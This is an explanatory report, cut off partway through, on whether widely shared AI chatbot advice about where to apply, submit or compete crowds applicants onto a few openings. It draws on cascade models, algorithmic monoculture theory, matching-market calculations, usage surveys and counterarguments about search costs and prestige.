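# Herding when millions ask the same AI model where to apply, submit or compete

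## What the question is and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, have become a common source of advice on which employer to approach, which journal to send a paper to, which grant call to answer and which contest to enter. In all of these cases more people want a place than can have one, so the value of the advice to one person may depend on how many others got it too. The concern is that one widely used model, by giving very many people the same answer, could pile their applications onto a few openings while others go short. ("Opening" serves here as the general word for anything with limited places that people apply to, submit to or enter.)

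Suppose several thousand students finish similar degrees in the same spring, with similar marks and CVs, and each asks the same chatbot where to apply. The model recommends the same half-dozen well-known firms to most of them. This is sensible advice for any one graduate, since the firms pay well and train their recruits. But the firms have only a few hundred places between them, and a regional insurer that the model rarely mentions ends the season with vacancies, even though its trainee scheme is good.

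This kind of harm occurs only when three conditions hold at once. First, places must be limited, so that each additional applicant lowers the others' chances or uses up scarce reviewing time. Economists call this congestion. Second, many people must get the same answer from a shared adviser, which can be one model or several that answer alike. Third, enough of them must act on that answer. The follow rate is the share of advised people who act on the recommendation. If it is close to zero, a model can recommend the same firm to a million people without consequence.

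Even where all three conditions hold, the model's effect depends on what the graduates would have done without it. Famous firms drew crowds long before chatbots, and a model that sends people to six of them may crowd the market less than a careers fair that sends people to two. Crowding can also harm graduates who never consulted a model but wanted the same firms. This is a spillover, an effect that advising some people has on the outcomes of others in the same market.

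### Copying, common signals and two other causes of trouble

Herding means that many people make the same choice because they copy each other or follow a common signal. The classic account of copying comes from two 1992 papers, Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Both show how sensible people can follow one another into a mistake. In a simple version, people take turns choosing between two options. Each has a private hint that points to the better option with probability, say, two-thirds, and each sees what earlier people chose but not their hints. The first person follows their hint. If the second person's hint points the other way, the evidence is balanced and they toss a coin. Once the first two have chosen the same option, the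 third does best to join them whatever their own hint, because the two earlier choices outweigh it. Later people learn nothing new from the third person's choice, so they face the same evidence and also join. This is called an information cascade. With these hints, the first two people have a two in nine chance of starting a cascade on the worse option.

People who share an adviser can make the same choice without watching each other. The graduates in the example may never meet or learn where the others applied; they choose alike because each received the same output. Gary Gensler made this point about finance in 2023, when he chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) quotes his warning about people "making similar decisions because they are getting the same signal" from one underlying model or data supplier.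 University rankings and lists of the best employers have long had the same effect. Unlike a published list, a chatbot's answer arrives in a private conversation and looks personal, which makes it harder for a user to notice that thousands of others have received it too.

Also, in the simple cascade model, an option gets no worse when more people choose it, so a herd does damage only when it picks the worse option. When places are limited, a herd can do damage even if the AI model is right about which employer is best. But people who ask the same AI model may get different answers, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and people describe themselves differently. Researchers therefore have to measure how far a shared adviser sends a common signal.

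Algorithmic monoculture is the wider term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm or on algorithms that behave alike. Much of the theory about it concerns the people who select applicants, which is a separate problem from herding among applicants. Ballestero and colleagues give a worked example. Half of all job seekers are highly productive. Two firms can each hire a quarter of the total, and each uses an AI system that reads either CVs or cover letters. Both documents are equally informative and equally noisy. A highly productive applicant scores 1 plus random noise, and any other applicant scores 0 plus random noise. If both systems read the same document, the firms are in effect hiring the top half of a single ranking. The cutoff is then a score of 0.5, and 69% of the people hired are highly productive. If one system reads CVs and the other reads letters, a good applicant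 who scores badly with one firm still has a fair chance with the other, and the figure rises to 73%. Every job seeker in this example applies to both firms, so the loss comes entirely from the two selectors making the same mistakes, not from applicants crowding into one firm.

A rise in the total number of applications is also different from herding. If every graduate sends out twice as many, every employer receives twice as many and the distribution stays the same. A chatbot that drafts cover letters in seconds could cause such a rise without naming any employer. Postings can also become more crowded because there are fewer of them, even if total applications barely rise. On Handshake, a US careers platform for students, postings fell by more than 16% in the year to August 2025 while applications per role rose by 26%, as Fortune (2025) reported. Total applications therefore rose by only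 about 6%, so most of the extra crowding came from the shortage of openings.

### How jobs, journals, grants and contests differ

The four kinds of opening all have limited places but otherwise have little in common. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though there are many exceptions.

| Opening | Places | Cost of applying | Several at once? | Who bears the cost of crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
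| Job | One or a few per posting; sometimes hundreds in a trainee scheme | Minutes for a standard application, hours for a tailored one | Yes | Applicants, in lower odds; recruiters, in screening time; overlooked employers, in vacancies |
| Journal | Page limits or editorial standards; online journals can expand | Small once the paper exists | No, most academic journals require exclusive submission | Authors, in months of delay; editors and mostly unpaid referees |
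| Grant call | As many as the budget covers | Often weeks of writing | Often, though some funders cap the number per person or institution | Applicants, in wasted writing; reviewers |
| Contest | A fixed number of prizes | Anything from a form to months of finished work | Usually, if the work fits more than one | Losing entrants; the organiser may gain from a larger field |

Sending a résumé to dozens of openings has never been easier, according to Axios (2026), so any one recommendation matters less to a job applicant. Someone who applies to forty employers will probably include the model's top six recommendations and thirty-four others, and most of the burden of crowding shifts to the recruiters who read the applications. (If all forty names come from the same model, the crowding spreads over a longer list.) An author, however, can submit a paper to only one journal at a time, so following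 a popular recommendation that ends in rejection may waste half a year. Grant applicants and contest entrants do the work before the decision, and they can't recover that effort once a crowd has formed.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is how unevenly recommendations or applications are spread over the available openings. If 1,000 graduates each apply to one of 20 openings and spread out evenly, every opening gets 50 applications. Suppose instead that the model recommends one opening to 400 graduates, four others to 100 graduates each, ten more to 20 each, and the last five to none. If every graduate follows the recommendation, the applications have the same distribution.

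The simplest measure is the top-ten share, the fraction of applications that go to the ten most popular openings. Here it rises from 50% to 90%. It means little without the total number of openings, because a top-ten share of 50% would be extreme in a market of ten thousand.

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of each opening's share of the applications, so it uses the whole distribution. The even spread gives 20 × 0.05² = 0.05, and the crowded one gives 0.4² + 4 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.02² = 0.204. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of openings, which is the number of equally popular openings that would produce the same index. It is 20 for the even spread and 4.9 for the crowded one, although fifteen openings still receive applications in the crowded one.

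The agreement rate is how often two independent answers to the same question name the same thing. If two of the 1,000 recommendations are picked at random, the chance that they match is almost exactly the Herfindahl index, so about 5% in the even case and 20% in the crowded one. Researchers can therefore estimate the concentration of a model's advice by asking it the same question many times, without any data on applicants. But this test can overstate concentration, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same CV will show perfect agreement and may still send people with different CVs to different places.

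A realistic case lies between nobody following the model's advice and everybody following it. The middle column of this table assumes a follow rate of 25%, with everyone else spread evenly across the options.

| Measure | Nobody follows | A quarter follow | Everyone follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications to the most popular opening | 50 | 138 | 400 |
| Top-ten share | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.204 |
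| Effective number of openings | 20 | 16.8 | 4.9 |
| Agreement rate between two applicants | 5% | 6% | 20% |

On these assumptions, the amount by which the index exceeds its even-spread value is proportional to the square of the follow rate, so when a quarter of applicants follow the model, only a sixteenth of the excess remains. The extra load on the most popular opening is proportional to the follow rate itself, so a quarter of it remains. The effective number of openings can therefore fall by only a sixth while one employer receives nearly three times as many applications as before. A study that reports only a market-wide index could easily miss the increase at that employer. Assuming that the other 75% spread evenly is also generous, because people who ignore the model may well favour the same famous firms.

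Applicants in such a market do best by choosing differently from one another, a situation Ballestero and colleagues call coordinated divergence. In the pure form of the game, all options are equally good and only a match does harm. Real openings differ in quality, so applicants want the better places as well as to avoid the crowd, and even a well-functioning market would spread them somewhat unevenly. Models do poorly even in the pure form. When the researchers rewarded players for giving different answers to open questions, such as naming a city, two copies of the same model still agreed 27% of the time on average, against 4% for pairs of people. These figures come from a game rather than from careers advice.

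### How many people ask

OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. The true number is probably lower, because OpenAI also says that multiple accounts and devices can lead to double counting, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 49% use chatbots. ChatGPT is well ahead, with 44% of adults using it, compared with 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot and 6% for Claude. These shares add up to far more than 49%, so many people evidently use more than one chatbot.

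Much of this use is advice of some sort. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing account for nearly 80% of conversations. OpenAI's summary of the same research, *How people are using ChatGPT*, classes 49% of messages as "asking" as opposed to getting a task done. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classed roughly 6% of a sample of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 as requests for personal guidance. Of those, 26% concerned work and careers, or about 1.5% of all conversations in the sample. That category includes questions about whether to accept an offer as well as where to apply. Claude's users are not typical of the population, but if only one in a hundred of ChatGPT's reported weekly users asked a career question, that would be 12 million people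 a week.

Surveys of job seekers report much higher percentages, but they define AI use more loosely. NACE, the association of college careers staff and recruiters, reports in *Ready or Reluctant?* (2026) that 46% of US students about to graduate used AI in their job search in 2026, up from 33% the year before. According to NACE's *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search*, the students who used AI that previous year mostly wanted help with cover letters (65%), interview preparation (64%) and résumés (62%), none of which involves choosing where to apply. *AI-Powered Job Seekers Are Twice as Likely to Land an Offer*, from the job board ZipRecruiter, found that 92% of job seekers with graduate degrees use AI in their search, against 60% of those who stopped at high school, but these figures don't measure how many ask AI where to apply either.

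A few surveys deal more directly with the choice of where to apply. In a 2025 survey relayed by Jikguard's *1 in 3 Americans ask ChatGPT to help them*, 47% of people who said AI was playing a part in their job or career change had used it to research new openings, and 18% had received a suggestion for a career they had not considered. PerceptionX (2026), a vendor whose press release deserves some caution, reported that 54% of job seekers who use AI ask it whether a company is worth pursuing, and that 89% use ChatGPT. Particle News cites a survey by the education firm EAB in which 26% of students had used AI in their college search. These surveys do not cover researchers choosing a journal or a grant call, and any figure for how many of them ask AI is a guess.

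AI models are also giving advice closer to the moment people apply. Since May 2026, users of the job site Indeed have been able to search its listings inside ChatGPT. Tech Newsday's *Indeed integrates job search into ChatGPT with new in-app experience* (2026) describes how users see openings matched to their qualifications and preferences. This matching might direct people with different profiles to different jobs, but it is less able to do so when thousands of graduates have nearly the same profile.

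There is little usage data on whether people act on the advice AI models give them. A survey covered by Fortune (2025) found that about a quarter of Gen Z had followed career advice from ChatGPT, and only 3% regretted it. The quarter would include people who followed advice to retrain or ask for a rise, as well as those who applied to a particular firm. Anthropic can see what Claude's users asked, but not what they did next or whom they would have asked instead.

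## The case that one adviser crowds the same openings

The case for concern rests mainly on theory, most of it about employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that every firm can end up with weaker hires when all of them use the same screening algorithm. This can happen even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own recruiters and worth using whatever the other firms do. People who worry about a shared adviser fear that a recommendation that helps each applicant who follows it may likewise hurt them all when everyone does.

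### Why better advice can leave everyone worse off

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A given candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither can see in advance who is best. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm from a common vendor. The two recruiters make independent mistakes. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

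A small example shows how this can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. That factor is 2 for the recruiters and 2.15 for the algorithm, so a recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 59%. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire before the firm knows whether it will choose first or second.

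| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 2.241 | 2.230 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.272 | 2.233 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it, and each ends up with 2.233, when each could have had 2.241 if both had kept their recruiters.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm hires the second person on the shared list, who is worth 2 on average. If both use recruiters, it hires the best person left on its own recruiter's list, who is worth 2.05. The separate list helps because it sometimes ranks highly a good candidate whom the first firm's list placed too low. The algorithm improves the first firm's hire from 2.43 to 2.47, but this gain is smaller than the second firm's loss. Each firm adopts the algorithm anyway, because part of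 the harm falls on its rival. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer.

The loss in this example is tiny, and the losses calculated in the paper are modest too. In one case with three candidates, firms that shared the algorithm did about 4% worse than firms with separate recruiters. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average hire was worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without. But an algorithm that is far better than the recruiters helps everyone, even when firms share it. Under the Plackett–Luce model, another standard description of noisy rankings, sharing causes no loss, and for some patterns of error a shared list even works better than independent lists of equal accuracy.

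*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when each firm picks the source of advice that suits it best, the total value of the hires is at least half of what the best possible choice of sources would achieve, for any number of firms and sources. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) The proof compares the two outcomes candidate by candidate. If at least half of the value in the best outcome comes from people whom some other firm hires anyway when firms choose selfishly, the market keeps that half. Otherwise, at least half comes from people who are still free when the firm's turn comes, and the firm could get someone at least as good, on average, by changing its source. Since no firm wants to change, the firms must already be doing that well.

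They call this answer "rather reassuring", but it depends on rankings that put any two candidates in the right order more often than the wrong one. The guarantee weakens if the advice is systematically biased, and disappears if there is no limit on the bias. This could matter for chatbots, which may favour famous names for reasons that have little to do with quality.

### What changes in a whole market

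A graduate job market is much more complex than two firms hiring one person each. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) model a market with many firms and many applicants, and fewer places than applicants. All firms prefer applicants with higher true value, but they can only estimate that value with noise. Applicants' preferences among firms vary at random. Under monoculture, all firms share one noisy estimate of each applicant, while under what they call polyculture, each firm forms its own.

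The market then settles into a stable matching, meaning that no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to what they have. In this set-up, that means every firm has the same cutoff score, and each applicant joins their favourite among the firms whose cutoff they clear.

When firms judge independently, an applicant gets a job if even one firm's estimate is high enough, so only the applicant's best score matters. As the number of firms grows, applicants' best scores closely reflect their true values, provided that extreme errors are rare enough. The firms together then hire almost exactly the strongest applicants, although each firm's own judgement may be poor. Under monoculture, every firm uses the same score. A strong applicant with an unlucky score is rejected everywhere, and adding more firms doesn't correct the mistake. The small loss in the two-firm case can therefore become large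 with many firms.

More surprisingly, applicants on average get jobs they like better under monoculture, which weakens the common objection that it is bad for them. Anyone who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them and can take their first choice, whereas when firms judge independently, many people have to settle for whichever firm happened to rate them highly. Monoculture also shuts out no more people than polyculture does, because the number of places is fixed and firms want to fill them. But it shuts out different people, and some strong applicants do worse.

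Another problem arises if employers judge some groups more uniformly than others. The theoretical study *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* found that higher correlation in one group's scores generally improves outcomes overall, but makes members of that group more likely to end up with no place.

### From employers to applicants

Applying these results to graduates who share a chatbot requires swapping the two sides, so that applicants use a common ranking to choose among openings.

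Applicants who share one AI adviser lose second opinions, just as employers do when they share a hiring algorithm. If the AI model underrates a regional insurer, it does so for everyone who asks, and no other adviser corrects the mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan expected their argument to apply beyond hiring, writing that people who rely on the same evaluations "miss out on hidden gems", whether the gems are job candidates, songs or entrepreneurs.

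But the swap also adds a problem that their theory leaves out. Their second firm can see that its first choice has gone, and it moves down the list without penalty. Graduates apply at roughly the same time without seeing one another's applications, and they learn of a clash only when they are rejected. A shared list therefore harms applicants more than employers, even when the list is accurate. Two firms that share a perfect ranking of candidates hire the best two people, and nothing is lost. But if a thousand graduates share a perfect ranking of single-place openings and can each apply to only one, they all apply to the same one and 999 fail.

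The benefit Peng and Garg found for applicants also depends on how much applicants' tastes differ. One set of their simulations had 1,000 applicants and ten firms with 50 places each. If tastes are spread evenly and the firms share a screening tool, nearly all of the 500 people hired get their first choice. If an adviser persuades everyone that the same firm is best, only 50 can, because that firm has only 50 places. As the researchers made tastes more alike, fewer applicants got their first choice, although shared screening still gave them jobs they liked better, on average, than independent screening did. Peng and Garg left open what happens when applicants also have to estimate what they want, as people do when they ask a chatbot where to apply.

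All 500 places still fill in these simulations, however similar the applicants' tastes. A stable matching in effect assumes that people rejected by one firm can keep trying others until no places are left. Where each application takes weeks or a rejection takes months, they can't, and some openings stay empty while people who would have taken them are applying or waiting for replies elsewhere.

### How many places go empty

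The simplest way to count those empty places is much older than AI. In *Looking into the Black Box*, a survey of how economists describe the matching of workers to jobs, Petrongolo and Pissarides (2001) trace it to the standard probability problem of throwing balls at random into urns. The applicants are the balls and the openings are the urns. Even with as many balls as urns, some urns get several balls and others get none.

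Suppose that there are V openings with one place each, and that U people each apply to one of them at random. A given applicant misses a given opening with probability 1 − 1/V, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/V) multiplied by itself U times. Call the number of applicants per opening the load, L = U/V. In a large market, the chance that everyone misses an opening is then very close to exp(−L), which gives two formulas:

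- An opening fills with probability 1 − exp(−L).
- An applicant succeeds with probability (1 − exp(−L))/L, because V(1 − exp(−L)) places go to LV people.

At a load of 1, both probabilities are 63%. At a load of 2, an opening fills 86% of the time and an applicant succeeds 43% of the time. At a load of 5, nearly every opening fills, but only one applicant in five gets a place.

An adviser changes the result by concentrating applications on some openings. Suppose 100 people each apply to one of 100 openings, and each opening has one place. Those who ignore the AI model choose evenly among all 100, while those who follow it choose evenly among the ten it recommends.

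| Followers | Favourites filled (of 10) | Others filled (of 90) | Total filled | A follower's chance | A non-follower's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 57.1 | 63.4 | – | 63% |
| 20% | 9.5 | 49.7 | 59.2 | 34% | 65% |
| 50% | 10.0 | 35.5 | 45.5 | 18% | 73% |
| All | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10% | – |

If none of the 100 applicants follows the adviser, each opening has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, chance of getting no applicants. So on average 63.4 places fill and 36.6 stay empty, even though there is a place for everyone. (The large-market formula gives 63.2 filled.) This waste occurs even without AI, because people can't see where the others are applying.

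When 20 people follow the AI model, the chance that the other 80 all miss a given opening is 0.99⁸⁰, or 44.8%. Only those 80 can fill the 90 openings the model does not recommend, so an average of 49.7 of them fill. The chance that all 100 people miss a given recommended opening is 0.448 × 0.9²⁰, or 5.4%, so an average of 9.5 of those ten fill, for a total of 59.2.

With 50 followers, only the other 50 people might apply to the 90 openings that aren't favourites. The chance that all 50 miss a given opening is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so on average 35.5 of the 90 fill. Nearly all 10 favourites also fill, bringing the total to about 45.5. Once everyone follows, nobody applies to the other 90 openings, and only 10 of the 100 people get a place.

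The first 20 followers reduce the number of places filled by only about four, because some of them apply to favourites that would otherwise have stayed empty. The next 30 reduce it by nearly 14 more, since by then the favourites are almost full and each new follower mostly takes an applicant away from another opening. People who ignore the advice have a 73% chance of a place when half the others follow it, up from 63%.

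So far the example has treated all openings as equally good, which makes following the advice a mistake as soon as others do it. Suppose instead that the AI model is right that its ten favourites are better, and that a job at one of them is worth 2.2 ordinary jobs. The first follower still has the usual 63% chance, because all openings are equally crowded at that stage, but of a better job. If 20 people follow the advice, each can expect 0.34 × 2.2, or about 0.75 of an ordinary job, against 0.69 from applying to one of the other openings. Each is therefore right to follow it, but the total value of the jobs people get has fallen from 71.0 with no followers to 70.5, so the group would have been better off without the advice. This is Kleinberg and Raghavan's result on the applicants' side of the market, and the loss is small, as in their own examples.

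The large losses further down the table differ from the earlier ones because they depend on people not knowing how many others got the same answer. When half the market follows the advice, a follower can expect only 0.40 of an ordinary job, while someone who avoids the favourites can expect 0.79. Nobody who knew this would follow, but people can't find out from a private chat how many others were told the same thing. The report later covers research on repeated congestion games, which addresses whether they would learn from a bad season.

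Ordinary recommender systems do little to prevent the uneven load. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026), a study of how to design job recommendations, notes that its system ranks vacancies separately for each job seeker, so it may send many people to the same vacancy and lower everyone's real chance of getting it. To avoid this, a designer would have to cap how often the system recommends each vacancy, or otherwise solve one assignment problem for all users together. A chatbot that answers each user separately has the same problem.

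The urn formula is deliberately crude, treating all applicants as equally suitable and having employers pick among them at random. Petrongolo and Pissarides call it too naive to describe a real labour market well. For instance, it implies that the average job search lasts 1.58 rounds when there is one unemployed person per vacancy and 3.16 rounds when there are three, but they say that real searches lengthen by more than that. Real data do show congestion, though. In the studies they survey, 10% more job seekers typically produce only about 5 to 7% more hires when the number of vacancies stays the same.

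A shared adviser weakens the assumption that people choose at random. Shimer (2005), a theoretical paper on how workers choose where to apply, explains why economists make that assumption. If identical workers all applied to one firm for certain, the firm would hire one and the rest would stay unemployed, so each would have a reason to apply elsewhere. If they all behave alike, the only stable outcome is for each to choose partly at random. Economists can usually take that randomness for granted because people differ in what they have heard and whom they know. A chatbot that gives similar people the same short list removes some of it. How much depends on how closely its answers agree, which audits of AI models have tried to measure.

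### When people can apply more than once

Most job seekers send more than one application, and Albrecht, Gautier and Vroman (2006) extended the urn formula to cover this case in *Equilibrium Directed Search with Multiple Applications*. In a large market with as many openings as applicants, where everyone applies at random, their formula gives each applicant a 63% chance of a job when everyone sends one application. The chance rises to 68% when everyone sends two or three, then falls to 67% with five and 65% with ten.

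When each person sends one application, the only problem is that some openings get several applicants while others get none. Extra applications add another problem, because several employers may choose the same person, who can accept only one of them. In this theory, an employer who is turned down has no time to approach anyone else, so its place stays empty. Fewer places would be lost if employers could go down their list after a refusal. When there are more than about two applicants per opening, even a second application from each person lowers the total number of hires.

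All of this assumes that people spread their extra applications over the whole market. If all 100 applicants in the earlier example apply only to the ten favourites, they can't fill more than ten places, however many applications they send. But if each person sends one application to a random favourite and another to a random opening elsewhere, about 64 places fill, even though everyone has followed the advice. This is slightly more than when each person sends one application and there is no adviser.

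Job seekers can easily hedge in this way, but authors and grant applicants mostly can't, so the case for concern is much stronger for journals and grants.

### When employers use an AI model too

More and more employers screen applicants with AI, so applicants and employers may come to depend on similar models. If that happens, some openings will get no applicants because people follow the same advice, the same people will be rejected wherever they apply because employers screen in similar ways, and each effect will make the other worse.

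Extra applications lose much of their value when firms judge applicants the same way. Peng and Garg proved that when firms share one estimate of each applicant, people who apply to more firms are no more likely to get a job, because a score too low for one firm is too low for all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a milder version of this in simulated job markets. When firms' preferences were random, applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to get a job as those who sent one. When all the firms used the same language model, they were only about twice as likely.

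Data on real applicants also support this, at least on the employers' side. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined outcomes from pymetrics, which supplies screening software to many employers. People who had sent between two and thirteen applications got the same result everywhere considerably more often than the study's baseline predicted.

Shared screening can also lead employers to crowd the same applicants. Suppose that all 100 applicants apply to all ten favourites, and that each firm makes one offer. If the firms judge independently and more or less at random, their offers go to 9.6 different people on average. If they use the same scores, all ten offers go to the same person. The nine firms that miss out then all choose the same runner-up. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026), a study of school recommendations in New York, draws the same connection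 between advice that crowds applicants and algorithms that crowd employers' interviews and offers.

If the advice and the screening agree closely enough, the chatbot sends a middling graduate to the same ten favourites as everyone else, and all ten reject them for the same reason. The 90 other openings have no applicants. Peng and Garg note that when people want the same firms and can apply to only a few, weaker applicants should not apply to their favourite, since it is likely to be highly competitive. An adviser that ranks employers by general reputation would fail to tell them this.

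### Where a crowd costs less

A crowded contest isn't necessarily worse for its organiser. An employer with one vacancy hires one worker whether three people apply or three hundred, but the organiser of an innovation contest wants the best possible entry, and more entrants mean more attempts at it.

In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) tested how the number of competitors affected results in 9,661 software contests on TopCoder, a platform where skilled programmers compete to write algorithms. The platform had set the same problem in several contests with different numbers of competitors, so they could compare results on the same problem. They found two opposing effects of similar size. More rivals meant a smaller chance of winning, so people made less effort and scores fell across the board. But with more people trying, it was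 also more likely that somebody would find an exceptional solution. Extra competitors made the best entry worse for routine problems with well-known methods, but better for uncertain problems that drew on several fields of knowledge.

The effect on individuals also varies with skill. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 755 contests to which the platform had randomly assigned 2,775 contestants. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* gives a theoretical reason for this. A larger field raises the score a strong entrant has to beat, which can make extra effort worthwhile.

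If a chatbot sends thousands of people to the same contest, the organiser may be delighted and the best entrants may try harder. But the other entrants have lower odds of winning and waste more work, and smaller contests that the chatbot doesn't mention get fewer entries.

Even the organiser's gain depends on entrants trying different things. If the quality of entries follows a bell curve, the best of ten independent entries is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 above it. But if three-quarters of the variation in quality is common to all entries, because everyone has taken the same approach, the best of 100 is only about 1.25 above the average, which is worse than the best of ten independent entries. People who ask a chatbot which contest to enter may well also ask it what to submit. If they do, the organiser gains less from them than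 from the same number of people working independently.

### The same worry in finance

Financial regulators raised the problem of a common AI adviser before most writers on job seekers did. Gary Gensler's warning about herding, quoted earlier, comes from his "Isaac Newton to AI" remarks to the National Press Club (2023). According to the legal blog Cooley PubCo (2023), he expected the economics of AI to leave one or very few dominant platforms. He argued that herding on such a platform could "heighten financial fragility" and that AI could add to the risks of an already interconnected financial system.

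Investors resemble applicants until they act on the shared signal. Investors who all buy the same asset push up its price, which makes it less attractive to the next buyer and serves as a warning to anyone watching. The serious harm comes if they all try to sell together. Applicants usually see no price or queue, so they have no warning before they apply. But crowding in one firm's graduate scheme is much less likely than a mass sell-off to spread through the whole economy.

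Gensler was describing a risk, not a crisis that AI had already caused. There is now some evidence of the behaviour he had in mind. Ballestero and colleagues cite 2026 field research by Cao and co-authors, which found that access to generative AI was producing monoculture in the cryptocurrency market.

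## The case that advice spreads applicants out or changes little

The calculations above compared followers of an AI model with people who spread themselves evenly over every opening. But real applicants can apply only to openings they have heard of, and most have heard of the same ones. People who doubt that a shared adviser will cause herding draw two different conclusions from this. Some expect a well-informed adviser to lead applicants away from the famous openings. Others think prestige and visible popularity decide where crowds form, and that an adviser can do little about either.

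### An adviser that knows more openings than its users

To find an opening, a graduate has to learn that an employer exists, what it does and whether it is hiring. This takes time and effort, which economists call a search cost, and most people stop after a handful of employers. When search costs are high, applications go to employers that advertise heavily or that friends have mentioned. Lower search costs mean people can find employers that suit them better and that few others know about.

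In retailing this is the "long tail" argument, named after the thousands of products that each sell only a few copies. *Goodbye Pareto Principle, Hello Long Tail* (Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester, 2011) found that a retailer's sales were spread more evenly across products on its website than in its catalogue, although both offered the same selection, and attributed the difference to easier searching. A chatbot makes searching easier still, because users can describe what they want without knowing what it is called or who offers it.

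Suppose 1,000 graduates choose among 100 employers, five of them famous. Each graduate has heard of the famous five and of three others, a different three for each person, and applies to one of these eight at random. Each famous employer then gets 125 applications and each of the others about four. Now suppose an AI model tells each graduate about another 32 employers, again different for each person. Each famous employer then gets 25 applications and each of the others about nine. The effective number of openings goes from 13 to 89.

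The result depends on the model giving different applicants different names. If it gives everyone the same list of the famous five and five others, each of the ten gets 100 applications and the other 90 employers get none. The effective number of employers falls to 10. Even so, the famous five are less crowded than before anyone asked the model.

The main reason to expect a chatbot to give applicants different suggestions is that they give it different personal details. A university ranking gives every reader the same list, but a user can tell a chatbot that they can't leave Leeds, need a visa or want to work on flood risk. An author can paste in an abstract and get journals that publish on its topic, while an author working from memory might think only of the big general ones. The chatbot can also take the user's chances into account and steer someone with middling marks away from a scheme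 that rejects nearly everyone.

Such detail can spread people out even if the model strongly favors well-known employers. Suppose the 1,000 graduates live in 20 regions, 50 in each, and the model always recommends the best-known employer in the user's region. Two graduates from the same region will always get the same answer, but no employer will get more than 50 applications, and two graduates picked at random will get the same recommendation only about 5% of the time.

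This is a good argument against assuming that one model gives everyone the same answer, but it is weaker for the many graduates whose profiles are nearly identical. It also depends on users supplying the detail and on the model changing its answer in response. The evidence from retailing may not carry over, because a shopper can keep scrolling through a website, while a chatbot typically replies with a short list. A model that has information on thousands of employers can still mention the same ten. Later sections cover audits of how much the lists vary, studies of sales concentration and trials of advice to job seekers.

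### Crowds that formed without AI

People also crowd into openings when they know the alternatives, so the effort of searching can't explain all crowding. Academic authors, for example, can all look up a journal's impact factor, which is the average number of citations in a given year to the articles it published in the previous two years. Many hiring and promotion committees reward publication in journals with high impact factors, so an author who knows thirty suitable journals may still submit first to the same one as everybody else. Telling such authors about more journals won't spread them out, because it doesn't change what the committees reward.

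US medical residencies, the training posts that new doctors need, were crowded with applicants well before chatbots could have been the cause. Jing, Seidmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Information Technologies and the Search for Top Talent in Competitive Job Markets* that in 2023, final-year students at US medical schools sent an average of 78 applications each and international graduates sent 144, nearly double the figures of a decade before. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, so most of that rise must have other causes. Jing and colleagues point to a central electronic application service and online interviews, which made applying cheaper. Citing earlier studies, they add that leading programmes now receive thousands of applications while less prestigious ones struggle to attract enough interest.

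However, crowding in applications did not leave many posts empty. Hospitals filled 94.1% of more than 43,000 first-year posts in 2025. After interviews, a central system matches doctors to hospitals using ranked lists from both sides, so a doctor turned down by one hospital can still go to the next on their list.

Prestige is usually related to quality, so it is hard to tell whether people are copying one another or independently recognising the best option. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, separated the two with an experiment now known as Music Lab. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people, mostly from a website popular with teenagers, visited an online market offering 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to any of them, had to rate each song they played from one to five stars,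 and could then download it free.

The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", each with about 700 people per experiment. People in these worlds also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so each world was a new run from the same starting point. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top.

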